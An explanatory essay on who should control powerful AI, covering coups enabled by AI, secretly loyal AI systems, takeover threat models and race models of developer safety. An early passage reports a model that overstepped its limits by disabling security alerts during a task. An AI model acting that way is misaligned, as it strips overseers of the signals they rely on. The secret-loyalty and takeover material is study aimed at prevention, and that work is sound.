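# Who should control powerful AI: one actor, a coalition or many

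## Three ways to arrange control over powerful AI

One question in AI governance is how many actors should control powerful AI. One company or government might hold systems that nobody else can match, several institutions might make decisions about such systems together, or many holders might each have their own. People who study the long-term dangers of AI disagree about which arrangement is safest, and the heads of the leading AI companies now argue about it in public.

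Powerful AI means AI that can do most of the work that matters for economic, military or scientific strength, including AI research, at least as well as human experts. In October 2026 the best public models still fell short of this in some areas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, tested six of them on eleven tasks from its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that none of the models reliably met the group's standards, and that the leading ones did best on coding and data analysis and worst on tasks that required broad judgment.

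### The terms of the debate

A controller is whoever decides what an AI system is trained to do and who may use it: a person, a company, a government or some joint body. AI is intent-aligned if it reliably does what its controller wants, whatever that is. Present systems sometimes fail at this in small ways. In October 2026, an OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, was helping a researcher repair an internal process and had been told not to send messages on Slack, an office chat program. The model interpreted this too broadly, as covering security alerts, and switched them off, according to 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. An AI takeover is a much larger failure, in which AI systems gain power for aims of their own, against the wishes of every human controller. In a power grab, a person or small group uses AI to take or keep power unlawfully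 or without any check. This can happen without any failure of the AI, for example if the army's AI systems obeyed the president rather than the law.

Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up AI research and capability climbs from roughly human level to far above it. A lead of a given length matters more when takeoff is faster. If capability on some measure doubles every year, a developer three months behind the leader has about 84% of the leader's capability, compared with 12.5% if it doubles every month.

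A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), people who believe such a lead is possible expect that the leader could quickly disable any rival's defences with little loss to itself, then stop all other AI programmes by threat or force. One possible result is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. The term is neutral and covers a democratic world government as well as a dictatorship or an AI system that had taken over. Singletons make people nervous because of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes practically impossible to reverse. A regime whose soldiers, police and censors were all obedient machines might be locked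 in, since it would have little to fear from mutiny or revolt.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

People use the word "aligned" for both AI and those who run it, which causes much confusion. An institution is aligned if its aims and conduct serve the public it affects, whether or not its AI obeys it. A well-meaning company may build a system that escapes its control, and a junta may build one that carries out every order.

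The risk of a junta makes the question hard. If disobedient AI were the only danger, the number of controllers would matter mostly because it affects how carefully each of them works, and success in alignment research would mostly settle the question. But rulers today depend on soldiers, clerks and engineers who can refuse orders, leak plans or stall, and AI that does whatever its controller wants will do none of these. Larsen, Dean and colleagues argue in *AI 2040*, a scenario built around a set of policy recommendations, that even if companies manage to align their systems, a tiny group or a single person will for some months control the world's only army of superintelligences (AIs smarter than humans in every way). They think some of the options those systems offer their controllers would amount to taking over the world. Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders even from its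 controller, but somebody would still have to decide which orders it refuses, so the question of who should have control would remain.

### Single, coalition and distributed control

Under single control, one actor holds AI that nobody else can match. A company that pulled far ahead during takeoff would be in this position, and so would a government that merged its country's AI companies into one secret project.

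Under coalition control, several institutions jointly make decisions about one AI project, or set limits on all projects, under agreed rules. At the end of November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI labs to agree on how smart superintelligence may get, with safeguards in place before each step up.

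Under distributed control, many independent controllers hold AI of comparable strength, and nobody decides for all of them.

These arrangements overlap. A coalition with a decisive strategic advantage looks much like a single controller to everyone outside it. Three companies in the same country are separate controllers only as long as their government allows it.

### Development, access, authority and oversight

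Control over AI has at least four parts, and an arrangement can spread one while concentrating another. Development is the ability to build the most capable systems. Access is the opportunity to use them. Authority over behaviour is the power to decide what the AI will do, refuse and favour. Oversight is the power of outsiders to inspect a project and, if necessary, stop it. Most disputes about "concentration" confuse these parts, so when one side argues for giving everyone access to AI, the other replies as if it had proposed giving everyone the means to build it.

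One of OpenAI's stated goals in June 2026, ThePrint reported, was to give everyone on earth a personal artificial general intelligence. Even with access that wide, if OpenAI runs the service, one company still builds the system and decides how it behaves. Releasing a model's weights, its learned parameters, spreads control further because anyone with the hardware can then run the model and change how it behaves. Overseeing the copies becomes nearly impossible. Users do not gain the ability to build the next model so easily, though. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

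Giving many people access to a model can help keep the number of developers small. In October 2022 Altman wrote to OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on home computers, before a competitor did. He listed as one advantage that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email became public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, and the programmer Simon Willison reprinted it in July 2026.

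The plan in *AI 2040* combines the four differently, spreading development across many companies while giving governments joint authority over its pace. Under the plan, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, and governments enforce common guardrails that delay superintelligence until 2040.

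Of the four, oversight is probably the easiest to have only on paper. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional scenario in which the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. A company called Apex gets three seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers, which favour Apex in ways that less advanced models cannot detect. Although the charter describes a coalition, Apex and another company's executives end up steering every major decision.

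### The danger of concentration and the danger of dispersal

80,000 Hours ranks extreme power concentration among the world's most pressing problems, on a list headed by AI takeover. It argues that power is still divided, since no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. Power stays divided partly because large projects need many people, who have to be persuaded to take part. A small group with a large AI workforce could do without them, seize or bypass existing institutions, and then use the same advantage to entrench itself. 80,000 Hours considers this outcome uncertain. A takeoff in AI capabilities might never happen, or might fizzle and let others catch up, and commercial competition might keep strong models widely available.

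OpenAI began from a version of this worry. Its founding announcement in December 2015 presented AI as an extension of individual human wills that people should share as broadly and evenly as possible, and its founders argued in interviews that if everyone had AI, no small group could use it to dominate the rest. Altman still voices this worry. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which he warned of a future where a handful of companies or people control AI. He added that fear of AI escaping human control could bring this about, because frightened people will trade a lot of liberty for safety.

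Others think dispersal is the greater danger. They argue that rivals cut corners to stay ahead of one another, and that the more people hold a dangerous tool, the more likely one of them is to misuse it. Without an authority above them, the holders also answer to nobody. Bostrom was interested in singletons partly because a single agency could solve coordination problems that defeat many rival powers. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in 2022 whether whoever first built controllable powerful AI could use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wants more government regulation of AI. His company has never released an open-weight model and, Wheatley notes, declined to endorse such models in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, hopes that the United States will gain a clear lead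 and then offer China and other adversaries a share of the peaceful benefits in return for non-proliferation.

None of the three argues that one company should be in charge. Amodei looks to governments and Aschenbrenner to democracies, and Altman keeps OpenAI's strongest models closed. As chief executives, Amodei and Altman also have a commercial stake in the rules they favour, which is a reason to judge their arguments separately from their positions.

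Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about what powerful AI will be able to do, which Amadori and colleagues sort into doctrines. Those who hold the dominance doctrine think the first developer of superintelligence will be able to control it and, through it, everyone else. For them, almost everything depends on who comes first. Under the extinction doctrine, nobody keeps control, so the number of developers matters mainly for how fast the work goes. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to automate a large share of human work without ever letting one actor overwhelm the others. If they are right, concentrated control is still a serious problem, but it is a problem of wealth, jobs and media, for which antitrust law and taxation are at least the right kind of tools.

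### Altman's three outcomes

In mid-October 2026, Altman described three possible outcomes to OpenAI's staff. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported them, and other outlets relayed the details. He prefers an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Companies would continue developing AI, and the body would enforce safety standards on all of them. What he called the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, would merge the main AI labs or channel their work through one consortium, similar to the physics laboratory CERN. The consortium would supply models to the participating countries. In the "Eliezer plan", named after Yudkowsky, one developer's AI learns to improve itself, and the developer uses the resulting wealth to deprive all rivals of computer chips. "Obviously I think that one's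 terrible," he said of the last plan, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026).

The nicknames are a little unfair. Yudkowsky used the example of burning all the world's GPUs (the chips that run AI) to illustrate how much power such an act would take, and 虎嗅网 points out that he said he was not advocating it. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed something far milder than a merger, a standards body modelled on the American financial industry's regulator. Companies would at first submit models to it voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

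The IAEA model leaves development distributed and makes oversight joint. The Demis plan gives a coalition control of one project, and the Eliezer plan gives control to a single actor. Altman's list omits competition among several developers with no common authority over them, which is roughly the present arrangement. *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路”*, an article by 龙 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports that Altman told staff OpenAI has to decide within a year which path to push for and could not give ground to competitors in the meantime. That is awkward because both of the outcomes he did not reject depend on agreement from those competitors or their governments.

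### How control is divided in December 2026

The most capable public models come from a few American companies and are close in capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart reported that, on 23 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first at 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had scored 157 in early September, so a three-point gap can close within weeks.

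Open-weight models trail closed ones by months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by counting the days since a public closed model first matched an open model's score. On 3 December the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag in cybersecurity, though that comparison predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A three-month lag is small at the present pace of progress, but during a fast takeoff it could leave open models very far behind.

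Computing power is distributed less evenly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. The American share is growing. It was 78% of what the world added in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own more than 70% of the world total, and that Google alone owns about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the three leading developers, do not own most of the computing power they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, so they depend on other companies' hardware. If takeoff depends on computing power, these shares may be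 a better guide to who could pull ahead than today's test scores.

All the capability comparisons cover only models that the public can use. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September and to everyone else on 13 October. Other gaps are longer or unknown. In early September, Altman told Axios that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). At the end of that month, he said OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra out of great caution, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, the site that 龙 writes for. A chief executive has reasons to talk up unreleased products, and caution is a good reason to hold one back. Still, if a company's unreleased models were half a year ahead of its rivals', every public ranking would show it as one of three near-equals.

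## How one controller could seize power and keep it

A hidden lead in AI endangers other people if its holder can use it to gain power over them. Seizing a country has always required many people to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. The main argument against single control is that an AI workforce would make their cooperation unnecessary.

### Why rulers have needed other people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. Political scientists model coups as coordination games, in which each person's best move depends on what the others do. Officers who join a failed coup or resist a successful one are in deep trouble, so most want to be on the side they expect to win. Plotters have to convince them that enough others will go along. *Extreme power concentration: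 a map and research directions*, a post by a member of the research group EuroSafeAI, applies this model to AI and argues that loyal AI agents would not need convincing. The post adds that democracies prevent coups mainly through a shared sense of who the legitimate ruler is, through professional norms, and by giving many officials the power to block a decision, all of which protect against a coup only if the plotters need people.

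80,000 Hours reports that many people expect that within a decade the leading AI projects will be able to run a workforce of millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking many times faster than a human.

The same AI workforce would help a new ruler stay in power. Strikes and civil disobedience work because a regime needs the people who take part in them. Davidson and colleagues think that AI workers could make both ineffective, and that the ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* defines such concentration as a small group severely disempowering most people in a way that becomes entrenched and sustains itself. This definition excludes a coup that collapses after a year but could include a slow, legal build-up of power.

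In a companion post, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), the three Forethought researchers compare this danger with AI takeover. In both cases superhuman AI seizes power, either for itself or for the small group that controls it. They consider the two risks comparably important but coups much more neglected. They also suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

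### AI that is loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors, and a second independent controller would help with some more than others. One is AI that is personally loyal to the head of an institution. A president could press for military systems that put his commands above the law. The researchers expect armed forces to be cautious about fully autonomous weapons but think competition could rush their adoption. Even without robot soldiers, an elected leader could use loyal AI in the civil service to carry out surveillance, censorship and propaganda and to identify political opponents, until he no longer faced any real opposition.

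A second AI company does little by itself to prevent a seizure of power. An army could buy from both companies and have all the systems take orders from the same commander. The second company helps only if it refuses to make its systems loyal to the commander and he cannot manage without that company.

A second controller inside the state may be more useful. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would like several branches of government to have access to the best AI systems. A legislature with its own AI, run independently of the president's staff, would be more likely to notice what the president's systems were doing. The legislature would still need people or machines that would enforce its decisions.

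### Secret loyalties

AI systems could also be secretly loyal to a small group, advancing its interests while appearing to serve the law and the public. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the leaders of AI projects, especially those who have already replaced their staff with AI that obeys them. A chief executive could tell this workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors, without any other human knowing. Because developers can copy AI systems, a few compromised ones could become an entire workforce.

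A second developer with equally good AI could help audit the first one's systems without relying on tools the first one built. It would also give buyers a choice. The report recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

Suppose, for illustration, that each provider's AI has a 10% chance of carrying a secret loyalty, independently of the others. A government that buys from one provider has a 10% chance that all its systems are compromised. With two providers, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance that at least some of its systems are compromised rises to 19%. Buying from two is therefore safer if a coup would need both sets of systems, but riskier if one set would be enough. To make both sets necessary, the EuroSafeAI post suggests requiring several parties to authorise any consequential action. The 1% figure also assumes that the providers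 are independent, so the second provider adds little protection if the same official can tamper with both.

### Exclusive access

The remaining risk factor is that a few people in a company or government might be the only ones with AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion or hacking. They could use it to build their power for some time before doing anything that looked like a coup.

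A second controller helps most directly here, because access would no longer be exclusive. Others could use their own AI to find weaknesses in their defences and work out what the first controller was planning. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects share their frontier systems with multiple stakeholders, and that governments oversee those projects more closely. Rivals with comparable AI might also deter one another. These protections require the second controller's AI to be about as good as the first's, which might be hard to maintain in a fast takeoff.

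### How a lead of a few months could become overwhelming

The top AI companies have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Cotra (2026) argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* that they might not stay this close in a fast takeoff, when a lead of the same length gives a much larger advantage. Cotra sees a good chance that a company with a lead of a few months at that stage would quickly develop AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

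Cotra then argues that people could come to depend on one company's AI for protection. AI can now find so many flaws in important software that developers have to use AI to find and fix them in time. Auditors, police forces and armies may eventually need AI for protection in the same way. If one company's AI were far better than everyone else's, no other AI could defend against it. People might have to rely on Anthropic's model, Claude, for example, to protect them from Claude. A government would then depend completely on the company. If the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, Cotra writes, the government would in effect be run by foreign double agents. The company might also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

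This second step is less certain than the first. Weapons require factories and materials as well as designs, and a government that noticed the danger early could send people to shut down the data centres on its territory. Much therefore depends on whether the government would act before it came to rely on the company's AI. Cotra herself says that the outcome depends on the speed of takeoff.

Keeping several companies at the same level of AI capability could make it less likely that one of them seizes power. Cotra thinks this would be difficult to engineer precisely, and that it conflicts with preventing AI takeover, because a tighter race leaves developers less time for alignment and control.

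### Cotra's two remedies

Cotra is more interested in two other measures. One would require companies to offer for sale any model they use internally. The other would require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train the models to do otherwise.

The sales rule is meant to prevent exclusive access. It would have made a difference in September 2026, when OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI could have withheld the model from customers only if its own staff did not use it either. But the rule would also make models available to people who would misuse them. Customers would also have less access than the developer. A company with more chips could run many more copies than its customers could afford, and it might cut them off in a crisis.

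Training AI to obey the law is meant to prevent both open and secret loyalties. But someone has to interpret the law, and a leader who controls the legislature can change it. Old laws may also permit things that were harmless only because they took too much work. For example, police may lawfully watch any public square but have never had enough officers to watch all of them at once, a limit that AI could remove.

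Cotra says both measures would need a third party to check that companies complied, since a company's own governance might not restrain its leader. A reader who comments as Linch thinks partial or full nationalisation of the AI companies is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. The executive branch would then have a great deal of control over how companies trained AI to behave and which models they released. The sales rule would do little to limit that control, because the government would be enforcing it on itself.

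### Losing power without a coup

Cotra's remedies are meant for a case in which one company pulls ahead. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if no company does. In their view, economies, states and cultures have served human interests because they needed humans to take part. When machines can do the work better or more cheaply, that need disappears. For example, a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less need to keep its citizens productive and content.

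A second controller does not solve this problem and may make it worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations that replace people to outcompete those that resist doing so, so competition between many holders of AI would push them all towards replacing people. The EuroSafeAI post argues that automation alone would shift power from workers to owners of capital, even with many AI holders, and that a runaway lead would amplify the shift.

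Citizens who still had the vote could use it to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. That is possible, but it is hard to say how far it would go, since every democracy so far has needed its citizens' work. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, distributed control can stop one group from ruling the rest and still leave most people with little influence over any of the groups.

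### How likely is rule by a few people?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter and on the forum LessWrong, gives probabilities for the main ways a very small group could take control. The LessWrong version puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%.

That figure assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people who control them intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both assumptions holding would put the overall chance at about 11.5%, plus whatever chance they gave to small groups taking control in other circumstances. The figure also excludes rule by larger groups, such as a circle of a hundred people.

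Most of the risk involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocratic state pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total. That share is smaller mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A head of government doesn't face that obstacle and already commands the army and police.

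Cotra's essay gives a reason to think 8% might be too low. If takeoff is fast enough, or the government already relies on the company's AI, officials may not see the danger in time or may have no safe way to respond. Linch's comment gives a reason to think 8% might be too high. Neither source includes numbers, so they can't show how large the figure should be.

The estimates are rough, and the author gives wide ranges around them. They combine the author's gut feelings with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. Breaking a question into smaller parts can expose a mistake, but the result is still a guess, and the 23% could easily be far too high or too low. The ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total because anyone can examine the reason for it, which is that governments have more means of coercion than companies do.

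### A president and one willing company

On Forethought's figures, having more AI companies would most clearly reduce risk in the 8% in which a company leader acts alone, because rivals with comparable AI could warn the government and help it resist. Another American company would not restrain an autocrat abroad, and might even help him if it spread American chips and researchers more thinly. So more companies doesn't always mean less risk, though people who favour distributed control often assume it does.

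The argument is weakest when a democratic head of government joins forces with a company, because he needs only one company to agree. If each company has a 20% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, his chance of finding a partner is 20% with one company and 49% with three. If the plan is equally likely to work in both cases once he has a partner, a takeover by this route is more than twice as likely with three companies as with one.

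But the plan might be less likely to work. The two companies that refused would still have their own AI, which they could offer to the legislature, the courts or the state governments. Three companies would be safer than one in this example only if resistance from those two cut the plan's chance of success by about three-fifths. They might manage that if their AI were as good as the partner's and the president could not easily take it from them. They would probably fail if the partner had a large lead, or if the president could cut off their business or seize their data centres before they helped anyone.

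The assumption that companies decide independently is also optimistic, because a president's threats could make all the companies in his country more willing to cooperate at once. Having more companies therefore makes this route harder mainly when something protects those that refuse.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

A dispute that began in the autumn of 2025 tested how much protection an American AI company has. Anthropic had supplied AI to the US military under terms that included bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, asked the company to drop all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans.

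According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic on 24 February 2026 that he had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power over" the department. If the company did not agree by 27 February, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could do no business with it. In March he formally labelled the company a risk under two laws.

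The department argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military operates. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, stresses the uncertainty when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a senior official, Emil Michael, pointed to Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which he said raised doubts about whether the company would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Michael's fear is a milder form of Cotra's fear that a government could come to rely on AI that a company ultimately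 controls.

Anthropic replied that it did not dispute the department's right to make military decisions. But it considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and argued that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. The state of surveillance law is also a problem for Cotra's remedy, because AI that merely obeyed the law might carry out mass surveillance wherever the law allowed it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic could not directly see how the department used Claude, and its two limits were contract terms that it had no technical means to enforce.

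The courts have disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco set aside one of the two designations and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She noted that Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential to national security days before he called it a threat. She also accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

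On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, under a 2018 procurement law. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions for ever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority also took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down during important operations. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority concluded that the president and the secretary should weigh such risks.

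In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

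Neither court found that Hegseth was planning a power grab, and the case concerns today's AI, which the military can still do without. Even so, it shows how a company's refusal can work and what limits it. Anthropic could refuse because the government did not own it, and it could turn to judges who answered to neither side. But its refusal covered only its own models, and the department could look for other suppliers. Refusing also put Anthropic's revenue at risk. It gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of the case.

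Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. If she is right, the government could make several independent companies obey it, and the number of companies would be a poor measure of the number of controllers.

Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. A company that had replaced most of its staff with AI would have far fewer people who could do that.

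## How rivalry between developers affects the care they take

Keeping several companies level with one another might stop any of them from seizing power, but it also gives each a reason to hurry. Precautions take time, staff and computing power that a company could spend on getting ahead. If every company cuts its precautions because it expects its rivals to do so, the result is a race to the bottom, in which all of them take risks they would avoid without rivals. Economists and game theorists have modelled when this happens and whether having fewer developers would prevent it, and a few researchers have also run experiments.

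### A race in which precautions cost ground

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide who wins, so a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

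Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, runs from 0, when a team does not care who wins, to 1, when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, so that each wins with probability 1/n, and one team considers lowering its level by a tiny amount ε.

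- The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. If the team wins, it can expect s, and if a rival wins, it can expect s(1 − e), so winning is worth se more than losing. The expected gain is εse/µ.
- The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now less likely to work. The expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en) when µ is below en. When µ is at least en, every team chooses complete safety and there is no chance of disaster.

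When µ = 2 and enmity (e) is 1, two teams choose complete safety. With three teams the chance of disaster is one third, and with five it is 60%. If the five teams are only half as hostile (e = 0.5), the chance falls to 20%. Enmity and the number of teams appear in the formula only as a product, so halving enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Many developers could therefore be fairly careful if they did not much mind losing to one another.

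The danger also depends on what the teams know about each other's capabilities and their own. With two teams, µ = 2 and e = 1, it is zero if neither team knows either capability. It rises to one third if each team knows its own capability, and to about 42% if each also knows the other's. In that last case, the leading team takes few precautions when the second team is close behind. This is a problem for the idea of keeping companies level so that they can check one another, because close rivals have the most reason to take fewer precautions.

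### When extra teams reduce the danger

Armstrong and colleagues found one exception to the rule that more teams mean more danger, which arises when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then risk low safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, their formula gives a 3.0% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. At µ = 1, where cutting corners improves a team's chances more, the chance of disaster instead rises from 56% with two teams to 72% with five.

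The model leaves out what the winner does with its power, so a dictator whose AI carried out every order would count as a complete success. It includes other teams' dislike of the dictator in e, but only as a reason for them to hurry. The result that fewer teams are safer therefore covers only accidents and AI takeover, and it has to be weighed against the greater risk of a power grab when fewer people control powerful AI.

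Armstrong and colleagues also assume that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. A developer with no rivals would then have no reason to take risks. But a real developer without rivals might be overconfident, or might not know how to make its AI safe, however slowly it went.

### Three labs and a commercial prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a commercial race and estimates how long it would last. Three labs go through takeoff, which begins with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable, uses 5% for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. The danger of a catastrophe grows with capability and the speed of progress, and shrinks as safety knowledge builds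 up. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain.

The labs go faster than they would if they decided together, for two reasons. They are competing for a prize, so when one lab improves its odds of winning, the others' odds fall. Each lab also ignores the losses its own speed may cause the others.

If one of three competing labs arrives a month later, it loses 0.25% of its expected payoff because money is worth less the later it comes, and another 2.5% because its odds of winning the prize fall. The hazard also falls, but only by a third as much as if all three labs had waited, because the other two are as dangerous as before. Waiting is therefore worthwhile for this lab only if a month's delay by all three would lower the hazard by at least three times its combined loss of 2.75%, or about 8.3%. (For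 small amounts, a 1% hazard is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe.) If a common rule slows every lab equally, nobody's odds of winning change, and a month's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the hazard by at least 0.25%.

| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
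| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2040*. He also assumed that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model is meant to show how much of a given risk comes from rivalry. It is not evidence that the risk is 75%, because that figure is an input. If Gan starts from 25% instead, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, which is a much smaller benefit in percentage points.

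The size of that benefit depends on two other assumptions. Gan leaves out revenue from customers and the good that better AI could do for the public, so the labs lose only 3% a year by waiting, which is why his common rule almost stops capability research. He also assumes that safety knowledge grows steadily with time. If it did not, a longer takeoff would only add months of danger, and the labs would have no reason to slow down even under a common rule.

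### More labs, or one careful lab

In the table, the risk rises with the number of racing labs. Gan gives each new lab its own computing power, and keeps the total hazard the same for any number of labs working at the same speed, to isolate the effect on their incentives. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, individual labs may slow down as others join, but in every case he calculated, the total risk still rises as the number of labs grows from one to five.

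Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that spreading a fixed pool of resources over more firms moves some of it from safety to speed. This raises total speed, and also the chance of doom if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers can help in some circumstances, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer, so the effect of adding a developer depends partly on who it is.

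A single careful lab does not achieve much in Gan's model. If one of the three slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would bring. A lab that slows only slightly may even make its rivals speed up, and this happens for a wider range of prizes when there are more labs. With three labs, the prize must be less than three times what each lab would have without winning it, and with five labs, less than fifteen times.

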